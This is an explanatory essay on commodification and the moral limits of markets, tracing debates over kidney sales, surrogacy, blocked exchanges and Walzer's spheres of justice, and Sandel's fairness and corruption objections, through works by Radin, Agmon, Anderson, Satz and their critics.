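# Commodification, blocked exchanges and the moral limits of markets

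## What it means to price, sell and commodify a good

Commodification happens when people start to buy and sell a good, or to think about it as if it were for sale. Most goods in a market economy are commodities, and nobody minds. But people disagree about whether a smaller group, often called contested commodities, should be sold at all. These include votes, human organs, sex, surrogate pregnancy and exemption from military service. The modern debate took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, when Michael Walzer, Margaret Jane Radin, Elizabeth Anderson and others wrote on what philosophers now call the moral limits of markets. They worried that buying and selling had spread into parts of life where it did harm. Their critics reply that any harm comes from something other than the sale.

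The example of a kidney shows how many different things the word "commodification" can cover. A woman can give a kidney to her brother. If they are not a match, she can give it to a stranger whose willing donor gives one to her brother in exchange. She can sell it to a patient, though most countries forbid this. She might sell it to a government that pays every seller the same fixed sum and distributes the organs by medical need. Hospital planners can also put a money value on a successful transplant, without any sale, when they decide whether to expand the transplant ward or buy dialysis machines.

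Almost nobody objects to giving the good away. Some people object to any payment for it, others only to letting a rich patient outbid a sicker one, and a few even to assigning it a monetary value in a budget. Critics with different objections want different remedies.

### Exchange, market and commodity

An exchange is a transfer of one thing in return for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) distinguishes market exchange from gift exchange by purpose: people trade in markets out of self-interest and exchange gifts to build relationships. A price is the amount of money assigned to a good. Supply and demand determine prices in a competitive market, but a government can also fix a price by decree, and an analyst can assign one, which economists call a shadow price, to something that nobody trades.

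A market is more than a single exchange. In *What Do Markets Do?*, the philosopher Satz (2010) describes markets as institutions in which many voluntary exchanges coordinate behaviour through price signals, so that people adjust what they do to what others do and are likely to do. Markets need property rights, enforceable contracts, a flow of information, some trust and a check on monopolies, and governments supply much of this in developed economies. Satz concludes that market trades are a public concern and not merely private dealings between consenting adults.

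The legal scholar Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "commodification". In the narrow sense, people commodify a good when they buy and sell it. In the broad sense, they also commodify it when they think and talk about it as if it were for sale, such as by weighing it in a monetary cost-benefit analysis. Radin calls a good market-inalienable if its holder may give it away but may not sell it, as the law provides for kidneys in most countries. Krawiec (2009) separates such goods from those that are illegal altogether and from those, such as the vote, that the state ties so closely to membership of the community that nobody may sell them or give them away.

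*A Mistake in the Commodification Debate* (Semrau, 2017) reports another definition, from Anderson, on which a good is a commodity when market norms alone govern how people produce, exchange and enjoy it. On that definition, a paid nurse need not be selling care as a commodity, and someone who pays nothing may still treat a good as one. Under the narrow definition, the planners of the hospital's budget have not commodified anything. Under the broad one they have, and under Anderson's the answer depends on what else guides their decision.

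### Four things that "the market" can mean

Writers on the limits of markets often use "for sale", "priced" and "on the market" interchangeably. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, distinguishes four "dimensions of exchange". The table illustrates each with a kidney example and lists the usual complaint about it. Agmon's "commodification" is close to Radin's narrow sense, but it explicitly includes barter.

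| Dimension | Meaning | With kidneys | Usual complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | A good passes from one person to another, free or not | A woman donates a kidney | The good should stay with its holder, whatever the terms |
| Commodification | People buy and sell the good, for money or for other goods | A state buys kidneys at a fixed price and supplies them by need | Buyers treat the good or its seller as a mere tool, or measure the good in the same unit as everything else |
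| Marketization | People trade the good within a market, at prices that follow supply and demand | Patients bid against each other | The rich gain power over the poor, and willingness to pay decides who gets what |
| Privatization | A public body hands a good or service to private owners or providers | A company takes over a public organ registry | The wrong kind of agent owns the good or does the work |

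The state scheme in the second row is the most useful case because two critics of kidney sales could judge it differently. A critic who fears that rich patients will exploit poor sellers, or that money will decide who lives, may not object to it, because one public buyer sets the price and need determines who receives a kidney. A critic who thinks nobody should pay for a body part will object to it as much as to an auction. Without the distinction, these critics seem to agree, and a defender of kidney sales may think that one reply answers both.

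Agmon finds this kind of confusion in the dispute over paid surrogacy. Anderson argues that a cash claim on a mother's relationship with her child violates her dignity. The philosopher Cécile Fabre answers that regulation goes a long way towards meeting such concerns. Fabre may be right if Anderson is objecting to the surrogacy industry, but her reply fails if the objection is to the payment itself, because regulation leaves the payment in place. Anderson writes of both, so the text alone does not show which objection she means.

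Some things can also be sold but not given away, such as the services of judges and soldiers. The state may buy a judge's services with a salary, but the judge may not hear a friend's case as a favour, and a litigant may not choose the judge. Radin thought there were few such things, but Agmon presents these services as a whole neglected group of them.

Agmon's definition fits the kidney swap less well. Taken literally, it counts the swap as commodification, because each side gives a kidney in return for a kidney, yet the swap troubles far fewer people than a cash sale does. Agmon's remarks on barter suggest a reason. Money makes a good comparable with everything else money can buy, whereas barter compares only the two things exchanged, so a kidney swap doesn't equate a kidney with cars or holidays.

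Agmon concedes that the borders between the categories are not sharp. For example, someone who buys a shirt to resell at a profit already relies on a market in shirts. A complaint can also belong to more than one row. A couple can treat an unpaid surrogate as a mere instrument, and then the fault lies in how they receive a gift. Agmon also says the list is incomplete. The value in the hospital's budget falls outside all four rows because nobody transfers anything.

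### Everything, nothing or some things

Radin sorts the possible views of commodification into three groups. Universal commodifiers hold that people may in principle trade anything that some want to sell and others want to buy, and they conceive of everything people value as equivalent to a sum of money. Radin grants that this is a caricature, though she thinks the legal economist Richard Posner comes close to it. Universal noncommodifiers, of whom Karl Marx is the leading example, hold that buying and selling as such makes for an inferior form of life. They have to explain how a society full of markets could justly become one without them, which Radin calls the transition problem. Market pluralists want markets for some goods but not others. Most writers in the debate are pluralists of some kind, and they need to explain which goods should be for sale and why.

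The best-known opponents of any such line are the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, whose thesis is the title of Cato Unbound's *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* (2015). In the chapter of the same name in their book *Markets without Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski (2016) deny that there are things people may properly own and give away but may never sell. They think people may sell kidneys, sex and votes. They accept that nobody should sell child pornography, because nobody should have it. They also accept limits that arise from circumstances. For example, it is wrong to sell a baseball bat to a man who has announced that he will kill someone with it, or to sell a camera after promising not to, although bats and cameras may ordinarily be sold.

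They also require critics to find a good that people may have or transfer for free but not for money, and then to show that no possible market design would remove the objection to selling it. If better contracts or more careful screening of sellers would remove an objection, they take it to concern how people sell the good, not whether they may sell it. The legal scholar Ilya Somin broadly sides with them in the same issue of Cato Unbound, but makes an exception for votes in elections and on juries because vote buyers are unlikely to have good motives.

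Agmon replies that even if the thesis is true, it does not follow that markets have no limits. The thesis would show only that nothing is wrong with selling as such, and arguments against alienation, marketization and privatization would stand. Part of this disagreement is about words. Brennan and Jaworski could count a state scheme with fixed prices as one more way of selling kidneys, and so as support for their view, while Agmon counts it as a limit on the market. A critic who objects to the scheme too disagrees about more than words, and has to meet the second step of the test directly.

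### The case for free exchange

Any argument against a sale has to overcome a strong general presumption in its favour, which rests partly on what the buyer and seller gain. Let *r* be the seller's reservation price, the smallest sum for which she would give up the good, and let *w* be the most the buyer would pay. If *w* is greater than *r*, then at any price *p* between them the seller gains *p* − *r* and the buyer gains *w* − *p*, for a total of *w* − *r*. If a woman would part with a kidney for $30,000 and a patient would pay $100,000, a ban deprives them of $70,000 of benefit by their own reckoning. The price only divides the gain, so a complaint that it is too low is not by itself a reason to stop the trade. A person who would not sell for any sum can keep her kidney.

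Welfare economics extends the point from one trade to a whole economy. Its first theorem, as Satz sets it out, is that every equilibrium under perfect competition is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could satisfy more of their preferences without someone else satisfying fewer. The second is that every Pareto optimal state is a competitive equilibrium for some starting distribution of resources (economists prove this under some further assumptions). A society that dislikes the result can therefore, in theory, redistribute resources first and trade afterwards. Since nearly every real policy leaves someone worse off, many economists use the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, which is in effect cost-benefit analysis. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay.

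The argument from liberty, in its purest form, starts from a right to property. That right includes the right to exchange what one owns, so a ban wrongs the parties even if it makes them richer. Satz adds reasons that do not rest on natural rights. Markets let people act without asking permission, leave a bad relationship and try new ways of living. They also let people who disagree about values deal with each other. A believer and an unbeliever, for example, can agree on the price of a Bible while disagreeing about its worth. A closely related complaint is that bans are paternalistic, since a third party who forbids a sale between informed adults seems to claim to know their good better than they do. In *Invaluable Goods*, a review of Radin's later book, the economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that the state is clearly better than individuals at deciding which goods are too personal to sell.

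The case is strong but conditional, and critics can challenge its conditions. The first theorem requires that trades have no effects on third parties, that information is equally open to all and that neither side holds one-sided bargaining power. It also takes people's preferences as given, so it does not address the worry that a market changes what people want or how they value a good. A Pareto-optimal outcome can include misery beside luxury, and even slavery, since abolition makes slave owners worse off. In the arithmetic above, *w* reflects the patient's bank balance as well as his need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many thinkers regard property as dependent on the state, which weakens the claim that the state may never restrict its sale. These objections do not show that any particular sale is wrong, but they do mean that the parties' agreement is only a starting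 point for deciding whether a contested good should be sold.

### Wrong to sell, right to ban, wrong to price

Three questions about a good such as a kidney are easy to confuse: whether it is wrong to sell it, whether the law should forbid the sale, and whether it is wrong to put a price on it when nobody intends to sell it.

A sale can be wrong even when banning it would be a mistake. Semrau argues that both camps in the debate overlook this when they judge a market by adding up its transactions. Even if every transaction in a market is bad, closing the market might leave the same people worse off by the critic's own standard. To justify a ban, one has to compare the world with the market to the best available world without it. Semrau applies this to Anderson, who opposes prostitution but would not prohibit it where prohibition drives women to starvation. Semrau says that a ban hurts women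 while they need the income and is unnecessary once they have better options. The second claim is hasty, because some women with decent alternatives may still choose to sell sex, and Satz thinks that such sales can harm the standing of women in general. But Semrau is right to require a comparison, which makes the legal question largely empirical.

Conversely, a ban may be justified even if the sale is not wrong in itself. Agmon imagines a social worker, Hanna, who sees nothing wrong in principle with paying to adopt a baby but thinks it wrong for supply and demand to set a baby's value. If no regulation can stop payments from growing into a full market, her moral objection to that market gives her reason to forbid all payments.

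Pricing without sale needs separate treatment because neither of the other answers covers it. A law against organ sales does not stop the hospital from pricing transplants in its spreadsheet, and a person who thinks kidney sales are permissible might still object to a budget that weighs a life against a car park. People can also compare goods without pricing them. As Agmon points out, they can judge a family heirloom better or worse than a car without a common unit of measurement. The planners who choose between a transplant ward and dialysis machines have to compare the two, but whether they must also express both in money, and whether anything is lost when they do, are separate questions.

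## Blocked exchanges and separate spheres of justice

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer proposed the best-known way for market pluralists to decide which goods should be for sale. He thinks this depends on what a good means to the people who make it and share it out. Money may buy whatever a society understands as a commodity, but a rich person should not be able to use it to get public office, an acquittal or a place at the front of a hospital queue.

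### From meanings to spheres

Walzer starts from the claim that goods have social meanings. People create goods together, and what a good is depends partly on how they understand it. Bread can be a meal or, in a Christian service, the body of Christ, and people would distribute it by different rules in each case.

The meaning of a good then determines who should get it. If people see medical care as a response to illness, it should go to the sick. If they see public office as work done for everyone, it should go to those who can do it well. Walzer discusses free exchange, desert and need as general principles, but holds that none of them governs every good. A good or family of goods with its own principle forms a sphere. His chapters cover eleven spheres: membership of the community, security and welfare, money and commodities, office, hard work, free time, education, kinship and love, divine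 grace, recognition, and political power.

This sets Walzer against theories that apply one standard to all social goods. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, contrasts him with John Rawls, who thought two principles were enough to regulate all the main social goods. A utilitarian goes further and would auction political offices if that produced the most happiness. Walzer considers the auction wrong because it ignores what an office is.

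On this view, injustice typically involves conversion, in which someone uses one good to get another that has no intrinsic connection with it. Walzer calls this tyranny. His general rule is that nobody should receive a good merely because they hold a different one, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive. People usually break this rule with money, but a minister also breaks it if she uses her post to get her children into a better school. Walzer discusses blocked uses of political power alongside his list of things that money cannot buy.

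### Monopoly and dominance

Walzer distinguishes complaints about monopoly from complaints about dominance, which people often confuse. A person or group has a monopoly when they hold all or most of one good. A good is dominant when having it lets people get other goods as well. Walzer sees nothing wrong with persuasive politicians holding most of the political power, but he objects when they use it to get things that have nothing to do with politics.

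Suppose a society has three members. Ana has the most money. Ben holds the only public office because he is the best qualified. Cara gets eight of a medical specialist's ten available hours because she is seriously ill. The society then lets people buy both the office and the specialist's time.

| | Money before | Money after | Office before | Office after | Specialist's hours before | Specialist's hours after |
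|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100,000 | $44,000 | No | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| Ben | $20,000 | $20,000 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | $15,000 | $0 | No | No | 8 | 3 |

Ana wins the office by bidding $21,000, which is more than Ben has. The specialist's time then sells for $5,000 an hour. Ana buys seven hours for $35,000, Cara spends everything she has on three hours, and Ben decides that his check-up isn't worth the price. Ana was ahead in one sphere and is now ahead in all of them, although she is no better qualified and no sicker than before.

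One remedy is to attack the monopoly. Walzer calls a society in which everything is for sale and everyone has the same amount of money a regime of simple equality. In the example, each person would get $45,000. Cara would then have to spend $40,000 on the eight hours she used to receive because she was ill, and the office would go to whoever bid the most for it. The equality would not last, because people would trade and some would get richer, so the state would have to keep redistributing. Walzer feared that ambitious people would then fight for control of a state strong enough to do this.

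Walzer's own remedy is to attack dominance. Ana keeps her $100,000 and may spend it on a yacht, but the law bars her from using it to obtain office or medical care. He calls the result complex equality, in which no citizen's standing in one sphere, or with regard to one good, can undercut their standing in another. Ben has power that Cara lacks, but it doesn't get him better treatment or a better school for his children, so the two are not unequal in general.

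### The draft of 1863 and the list of blocked exchanges

In the chapter *Money and commodities*, Walzer adopts Marx's description of money as a universal pander, which brings people and goods together across every natural and moral barrier. He asks what money can buy before asking how a society should distribute it, because how much its distribution matters depends on what it can buy.

Walzer's example is the American Civil War draft. Under a law Congress passed in March 1863, a drafted man could avoid service by hiring a substitute or paying the government $300. The fee was nearly a year's wages for an unskilled labourer. Congress had meant it to help ordinary workers, since some substitutes cost as much as $1,500. Some cities and counties subsidized the fee, and insurance societies sold policies that covered it, but opponents still called the conflict a rich man's war and a poor man's fight.

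Subsidies and insurance partly answer the complaint that only the rich could afford to escape service, but they do not answer Walzer's objection. He regards fighting for the republic as something people owe as citizens, and a state that imposes a dangerous duty on everyone cannot then sell exemptions from it, at $300 or at any lower price.

It is less certain that Americans of the time shared this understanding. *The Economics of US Civil War*, a study of conscription, notes that the fee applied in only the first two of four draft calls, though draftees could also hire substitutes. Draftees made up a small percentage of those who served, and the study questions whether the rioters opposed conscription itself. The riots show that many people hated the law, but they are weaker evidence of a shared belief that no one may pay another man to fight in his place.

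After discussing the draft, Walzer lists fourteen kinds of exchange that he thinks American society blocks. The philosopher Judith Andre built a wider taxonomy of such limits in *Blocked Exchanges* (1992). She asks about ownership, alienation and how a market affects exchanges, other dealings between people and those who take part. Dominance is only one of several kinds of limit in her scheme. Questions like hers divide Walzer's list roughly as follows.

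| Reason for the block | Items on Walzer's list |
|---|---|
| Nobody may own the thing at all | Human beings |
| The right belongs to each person and is not theirs to trade away | Freedom of speech, press, religion and assembly; rights to marry and have children; the right to leave the political community |
| The community imposes the burden on its members as members | Exemptions from military service, jury duty and other communal work |
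| Money would give its holders control over public power or basic services | Political power and influence, including votes; criminal justice; political office; basic services such as police protection and schooling |
| Payment cannot deliver the real thing | Prizes and honours; divine grace; love and friendship |
| The seller has no decent alternative | Desperate exchanges |
| The act or possession is wrong even without payment | Criminal sales, such as contract killing or the sale of stolen goods |

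Only the fourth row is mainly about dominance. The ban on slavery would still be justified if everyone had the same income, because it rests on the principle that people are not property. Friendship needs no law to block its sale, since someone who pays another person to act as a friend gets company or flattery but not a friend. (The corruption objection is separate and concerns goods that can be sold but that payment spoils.) Brennan and Jaworski, who hold that people may sell whatever they may give away, can accept the bans on slavery and contract killing, because nobody may give those things away either. The length of the list therefore makes the case against selling as such look stronger than it is.

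Of the blocked exchanges Walzer lists, desperate exchanges fit his theory of separate spheres least well. These are trades of last resort, which societies limit through minimum wages, maximum hours and safety rules. Labour is an ordinary commodity in a market economy, and these laws forbid only selling it on certain terms. They are needed because a desperate worker would accept almost any terms, while a worker with savings and other offers would need much less protection. Walzer connects the limits to the ban on slavery, as a protection against smaller losses of freedom. That may justify them, but it is an argument about poverty and power within the sphere of money. It does not depend on money crossing into another sphere, and it would apply even to a good whose social meaning nobody disputes.

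### Whether the meanings are shared

The theory works only if a society has shared understandings to interpret. Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that Americans had the shared understandings Walzer needed. His main example was medical care. Walzer had argued that because Americans spent public money on research, hospitals and doctors' fees, they had to make the resulting services equally available to everyone. Dworkin answered that the same Americans let the rich buy far better treatment than the poor received, a fact Walzer had not counted when interpreting what medicine meant to them.

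Elections raise a similar difficulty. Dworkin observed that wealth influences politics mostly by buying television time, not votes. Those who favour spending limits say that money should not buy office, and their opponents appeal to property and free speech. The two sides disagree about which sphere the question belongs to. Dworkin suspected that Walzer tacitly assumed that the spheres exist in advance and that a society must accept each one whole or not at all.

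Walzer denied this in a letter to The New York Review of Books that July. He accepted that a good might have a mixed principle of distribution and that the boundaries of what counts as a commodity or an office could change. He said that people who disagree within a tradition still share some understanding, as both sides of the dispute over affirmative action do when they accept that office has some connection with talent. When people come from radically different cultures, he said, politics has to work out an accommodation between them. Walzer proposed to look for the best interpretation of a tradition in the way that Dworkin's own imaginary judge, Hercules, decides hard cases, by working out the principles behind the existing law.

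The borrowing gave Dworkin his best argument. When several principles fit the law about equally well, Hercules chooses the one that comes closest to what abstract justice requires. American medical practice allows at least three readings: that care should be distributed by the market, with some mistaken exceptions; that it should be distributed by need, with some lapses; or that justice requires exactly the existing mixture. If Walzer prefers the second because it is more just, he is using a standard that does not come from convention, and without one it is hard to see why his reading is better. In his letter, Walzer distinguishes deep and inclusive interpretations from shallow and partisan ones, but a defender of the mixture could claim depth and inclusiveness too.

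Walzer's account of blocked exchanges works better for some cases than for others. Almost everyone agrees that judges should not sell verdicts, and Walzer explains that agreement well. Kidneys and surrogate pregnancies are contested commodities because people disagree about what they are and what respect for them involves. Walzer's method therefore gives the least guidance on these cases, where it is most needed. In *Moral Membership in a Postliberal State*, Rosenblum also questions whether Walzer's idea of shared moral understanding suits a heterogeneous society at all.

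Dworkin also objected that a theory of this kind leaves too much of the existing order alone. He said that Walzer's account makes a caste system just in a society whose traditions accept it, whereas "justice is our critic not our mirror". In his rejoinder he added that the picture of separate moral cultures, each owed respect, had long been associated with political conservatism. Walzer complained that Dworkin had given a very partial account of his views on caste. He also replied that social critics seldom invent their principles. They appeal to standards their listeners already hold when they point out that the rich are buying offices, that punishment falls on the poor instead of the guilty, or that Party members keep the best goods for themselves.

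That is a fair description of much successful protest, and Walzer was no conservative. Knoll notes that he thought decentralized democratic socialism was right for his own society. The objection has more force against his method. A critic can use that method to condemn bribery where people understand office as a public trust, but it gives her much less to say where people sincerely believe that office belongs to those of high birth.

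### How much equality complex equality brings

In *Against "Complex Equality"*, Arneson (1990) argued that the ideal is barely egalitarian. Suppose Ana is the richest of the three, the ablest candidate for office and the best student. If she receives each good by the principle proper to it, she leads in each of those spheres without converting one good into another, so complex equality holds however far Ben and Cara fall behind.

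Walzer had foreseen that the same people might come out ahead in every sphere, and Arneson quotes his two answers. The first was that he expected many small inequalities, with different people ahead in different spheres. The second was that if the same people did come out ahead everywhere, it would show that a society of equals was not a real possibility. Arneson found no support for the expectation, since a market left to its own principle can produce very large inequalities. He thought the second answer relied on the notion of equality Walzer had set aside, because "a society of equals" there has to mean people with roughly equal shares.

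Arneson adds that respecting social meanings can work directly against equality. He cites a study of Chinese factories where Communist Party officials gave scarce consumer goods to politically loyal workers. Employees generally accepted this patronage as part of what industrial work meant. Walzer's principle implies that the officials distributed the goods correctly, but Arneson thinks it would have been better for equality to reward good work and use the gains to help the poorer countryside.

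Knoll defends Walzer by reading complex equality as every citizen's equal freedom from domination, so large differences in income need not count against it. Walzer's preface supports this reading, since it describes the aim of egalitarian politics as a society with no more masters and no more slaves. But Arneson had also argued against this version, because people can dominate others inside a sphere while following its accepted rules. Feudal custom approved of lords ruling serfs, and many societies have approved of husbands ruling wives and managers ruling workers.

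Walzer can more easily condemn domination that crosses from one sphere into another than domination within a single sphere. George Pullman, the railway-car manufacturer, built a town around his factory and tried to govern his workers' lives as he governed his machines. Walzer can explain why owning the factory gave Pullman no right to rule the town. To condemn harsh command on the factory floor, he would have to show that the society's own understanding of work already rules it out. His theory limits how far an advantage can spread, but it does not guarantee equality or freedom within any one sphere.

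### Money in every sphere, and power without a sale

Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer mischaracterizes money's influence on social meanings and is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. Money is already used in every sphere. States pay judges and churches pay roofers, but neither payment lets a rich man buy a verdict or salvation. What a payment decides matters more than whether one is made. Waldron agrees that some monetary transactions are wrong, but he explains the wrong differently and wants people to re-examine the meanings of goods. Walzer had already conceded in a 1983 letter that the boundary around commodities can move, though he would still look for the reasons to move it within a society's own understandings.

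Dominance can also arise where nobody buys anything. The philosopher Tamar Sharon has applied Walzer's theory to technology companies that enter health care, and the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic are an example of the problem. In 2020 Apple and Google built software for such apps and gave it to health authorities for free. They also set its terms, which ruled out designs that matched contacts in a central database, although some governments wanted one. A ban on selling health care would not have prevented this. A follower of Walzer can still object that the two companies gained a say over public health policy through their success in selling phones and software, which did not qualify them for it. This objection applies even if their design protected privacy better than the alternative. Turning it into a rule, however, requires deciding who should make such decisions, and officials,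 doctors and patients may each understand public health differently.

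## The fairness objection and the corruption objection

Walzer's list of blocked exchanges mixes two worries. Desperate exchanges are troubling because one party is poor, while the sale of a prize or a public office would be troubling even if everyone had the same amount of money. The political philosopher Michael Sandel (1998) separated these worries in his Tanner Lectures at Oxford, *What Money Can't Buy*. He called the first an argument from coercion and the second an argument from corruption. In a later essay for Boston Review, he renamed the first the fairness objection. He thought the corruption objection was more fundamental, and critics have attacked it much harder.

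### A test for telling them apart

Suppose a peasant sells a kidney to feed his family. The fairness objection is that hunger forced him to sell, so his agreement was not really voluntary. This objection would not apply in a society where nobody was desperate and nobody could impose unfair terms, so it is not an objection to kidney sales as such. The corruption objection is that selling a kidney degrades the human body, which, if right, applies equally when the seller is rich.

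If an objection to a sale would no longer hold between a buyer and seller who were equally rich and equally well informed, it is about fairness. Sandel's example is prostitution. Some people condemn it because poverty or addiction drives women into it, and others would condemn it even if a wealthy prostitute enjoyed her work.

Sandel also considered the American volunteer army, which he described as a labour market for soldiers. African Americans made up 30 percent of the army troops sent to the Gulf War, almost three times their share of the population, and the children of the richest 15 percent enlisted at a fifth of the national rate. These figures support a fairness objection, which a government could meet without a draft by giving poor recruits better alternatives. Sandel would still object, because he holds a republican view of citizenship, on which people are free when they share in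 governing themselves. Sharing in self-government requires a sense of obligation to fellow citizens, and he thought that relying heavily on markets to fill the army corrupts this ideal of citizenship.

An objection can pass the test without being about corruption, however. The sale of a vote between two rich, well-informed people may still harm everyone else if the buyer governs badly. Someone can object to that harm to third parties without having any view about what money does to the meaning of voting. The fairness objection also covers more than consent. In his Boston Review essay, Sandel discussed universities that admit the children of generous donors. The unfairness he described falls on applicants with poorer parents, who are not parties to the deal. Equal wealth would remove that unfairness too, so the objection is still correctly classed as one about fairness under the test.

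### The Baby M case

Sandel's main case was a dispute over paid surrogacy in New Jersey. William and Elizabeth Stern engaged Mary Beth Whitehead to conceive a child with Mr Stern's sperm, carry it to term and give it up. After the birth Whitehead changed her mind and fled to Florida with the baby. A lower court upheld the contract in 1987, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down in 1988. The higher court gave Mr Stern custody but voided his wife's adoption of the child and recognised Whitehead as the legal mother, with visiting rights.

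The wealth half of the test is easier to apply. Sandel put the usual surrogate's fee at $10,000 and the broker's at $15,000. If Whitehead had been as rich as the Sterns, nobody could say that need had pushed her to sign. Information is harder to equalise, because a woman cannot know before a pregnancy how strongly she will bond with the child. The Sterns' lawyers replied that Whitehead already had children. Sandel answered that bearing a child to keep does not teach a woman what it is like to bear one and give it up for money. But a woman who had been a surrogate before would know, and a contract could allow any surrogate to change her mind after the birth.

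Sandel thought that even a fully informed and voluntary surrogacy agreement was open to objection. The lower court had held that Mr Stern merely hired a woman to perform a service. Sandel found this strained, because the contract also required Whitehead to give up her rights as a mother. It even allowed the Sterns to refuse a baby born with an abnormality, although they would have had to support it. The Supreme Court called the arrangement the sale of a child, or at least of a mother's right to her child, and declared that "there are, in a civilized society, some things that money cannot buy." To explain why, Sandel drew on Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that the social practice of pregnancy rightly promotes an emotional bond between mother and child, and that a surrogacy contract requires the mother to suppress it.

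Sandel then compared surrogacy with the business of Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia who secretly sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. Unmarried pregnant women came to Hicks for abortions, which were illegal at the time, and he persuaded some of them to carry the child to term. Sandel thought this trade was easier to excuse than commercial surrogacy because Hicks found homes for babies who were already on the way, whereas a surrogacy broker recruits women to conceive for money. In Sandel's view, planning the pregnancy in advance makes the surrogate's consent more reliable but also makes the practice worse.

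The two objections are less independent in surrogacy than Sandel suggests. If a surrogate may keep the baby, her fee looks more like payment for carrying a pregnancy and less like the price of a child. A clause that protects her consent therefore also changes what she sells. The child is also a third party. Someone who fears that surrogacy harms children has an objection that passes the test, but it rests on evidence about children rather than on the proper purpose of pregnancy.

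### How a sale could damage a good

In his Boston Review essay, Sandel arranges examples by how much of the good survives a sale. Nobody can buy a friend, and an auctioned Nobel Prize would no longer honour anyone's work. A best man can buy a wedding toast online for $149, and it may move the couple to tears, but it would mean less to them if they learned where it came from. A kidney works equally well whether or not the patient paid for it. Sandel presents these cases as points along one range, but the gap between the toast and the kidney is by far the largest, because a kidney's value to the patient, unlike the value of a friend, a prize or a toast, does not depend on why someone provided it. Since payment leaves the organ unchanged, a critic of kidney sales has to explain what else it damages.

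Anderson gives a fuller account of the damage in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), where she argues that people value things in different ways, not merely to different degrees. One way is use, which means treating a thing as a means to one's own ends. Respect is appropriate to persons, love to a child, and appreciation to a painting or a canyon. Each way of valuing has its own norms for how to treat a thing, and a commodity is a thing that people may properly treat according to market norms.

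Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, sets out the five features that Anderson attributes to these norms:

- Buyers and sellers can deal with each other as strangers.
- Each may pursue their own advantage within the law.
- The seller can keep people who do not pay from enjoying the good.
- The market responds to what people want and ignores their reasons for wanting it.
- A dissatisfied customer goes elsewhere and has no right to help design the product.

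These features suit goods such as shirts and cars, which are properly valued for their use. They explain more precisely what Anderson finds wrong with commercial surrogacy. The Sterns had the right to refuse an abnormal baby, as a dissatisfied customer can refuse a product, but parents do not ordinarily have that right.

In Boston Review's *For-Profit Corruption*, Anderson responded to Sandel by distinguishing two ways markets can corrupt a good. Constitutive corruption affects goods whose value lies partly in people's reasons for providing them. For example, a prize for merit no longer recognises merit if the jury sells it to the highest bidder, however well the auction is designed. Instrumental corruption affects goods whose value does not depend on the provider's motive. Blood is one such good, because a hospital can define an adequate supply without asking why donors gave. The worry is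 that payment gives providers a reason to compromise the blood's quality, for example by concealing an infection, or to inflate its price.

Evidence can therefore confirm or refute claims of instrumental corruption, and better screening might fix the problem. Claims of constitutive corruption require an argument about what the good is. Which kind of corruption an example shows can depend on how one describes the good. Blood is a medical supply, but giving it to strangers is also a social practice partly defined by generosity. A paid system could deliver perfectly safe blood and still replace that practice with another. Anderson finds both kinds of corruption in American medicine. Doctors whose pay depends on blood-pressure readings may neglect parts of their patients' health that nobody measures, and hurried appointments weaken the trust that is part of what care means.

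### What a sale shows about how people value a good

Satz agrees that markets shape culture and human relationships, but in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* she denies that corruption is a good guide to which goods should be for sale. Selling friendship destroys it, and the same is true of a few other goods. Outside those cases, she sees no close connection between selling a thing and valuing it in a particular way. People can believe that food is a basic human need and still sell spaghetti. A paid carer can love the children she looks after. A religious person can buy or sell a Bible without thinking that its price measures its worth.

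Anderson can answer this objection because she calls a good a commodity only if market norms alone govern it. Market norms may govern the purchase of a Bible, but religious norms govern how its owner reads and keeps it. This answer protects her theory from the example but concedes most of Satz's point. A critic can conclude very little from the sale of a thing alone, and has to look at what else governs how people treat it.

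Satz adds that the law may have no reason to interfere with a degrading sale, since a liberal society gives people "the right to be crude". She also suspects that many objections that sound like corruption are really about inequality. As evidence, she cites a kidney exchange in which doctors had recently linked 60 people in the longest chain of transplants yet. The public accepted this far more readily than a kidney market. She thinks this is because money could not buy a place in the chain, so rich and poor took part on equal terms.

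Agmon's remarks on barter suggest another explanation, since people who swap kidneys compare one kidney with another and never with a car. To decide between the two explanations, it would help to know how people react to kidney sales that are stipulated to be fair. Koplin (2018), in *Commodification and Human Interests*, cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which many people still objected to organ markets after reading a scenario designed to remove exploitation and unfair distribution. That counts against Satz's explanation, but not decisively, because people may not have believed the scenario. Koplin also cites experiments by Edward Royzman and colleagues, who asked people about a case of incest described as harmless. Those who kept condemning it without apparent reasons were mostly those who doubted that such an act could be harmless.

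### Where the standard of proper valuation comes from

Any corruption objection needs a standard for how people ought to value a good, and Sandel saw problems with both obvious sources. If the standard comes from a society's current understandings, a society that starts selling more things has changed those understandings, so nobody can criticise it. Dworkin raised this problem against Walzer. If the standard comes from the essential nature of a practice such as pregnancy, the critic has to claim that the practice's purpose is fixed.

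Sandel proposed to avoid both by reasoning from one case to another and revising his initial intuitions in light of the comparison. For example, defenders of surrogacy argue that women should be free to sell their reproductive capacity because men may already sell sperm. Sandel accepted the analogy but thought that doubts about surrogacy should extend to sperm banks as well, including one that was offering Harvard students $35 a specimen, up to three times a week. The method can show that two judgements conflict but not which to give up, so a reader with no qualms about sperm banks can use the same comparison to accept paid surrogacy.

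Wells (2014) argues in *Review of Michael Sandel’s What money can’t buy* that Sandel in practice settles such conflicts by appealing to what he grew up with. Sandel objects to bought wedding toasts, but politicians routinely pay people to write their speeches and hardly anyone minds. Life insurance was morally controversial in the nineteenth century, yet Sandel criticises only its newer uses. Wells concludes that Sandel relies on readers' disgust where he should give an argument. He adds that the older meanings of a practice can be oppressive. Treating the family as a place for love and not commerce helped shield domestic tyranny from criticism, and feminists campaigned for paid work partly to give women a way out.

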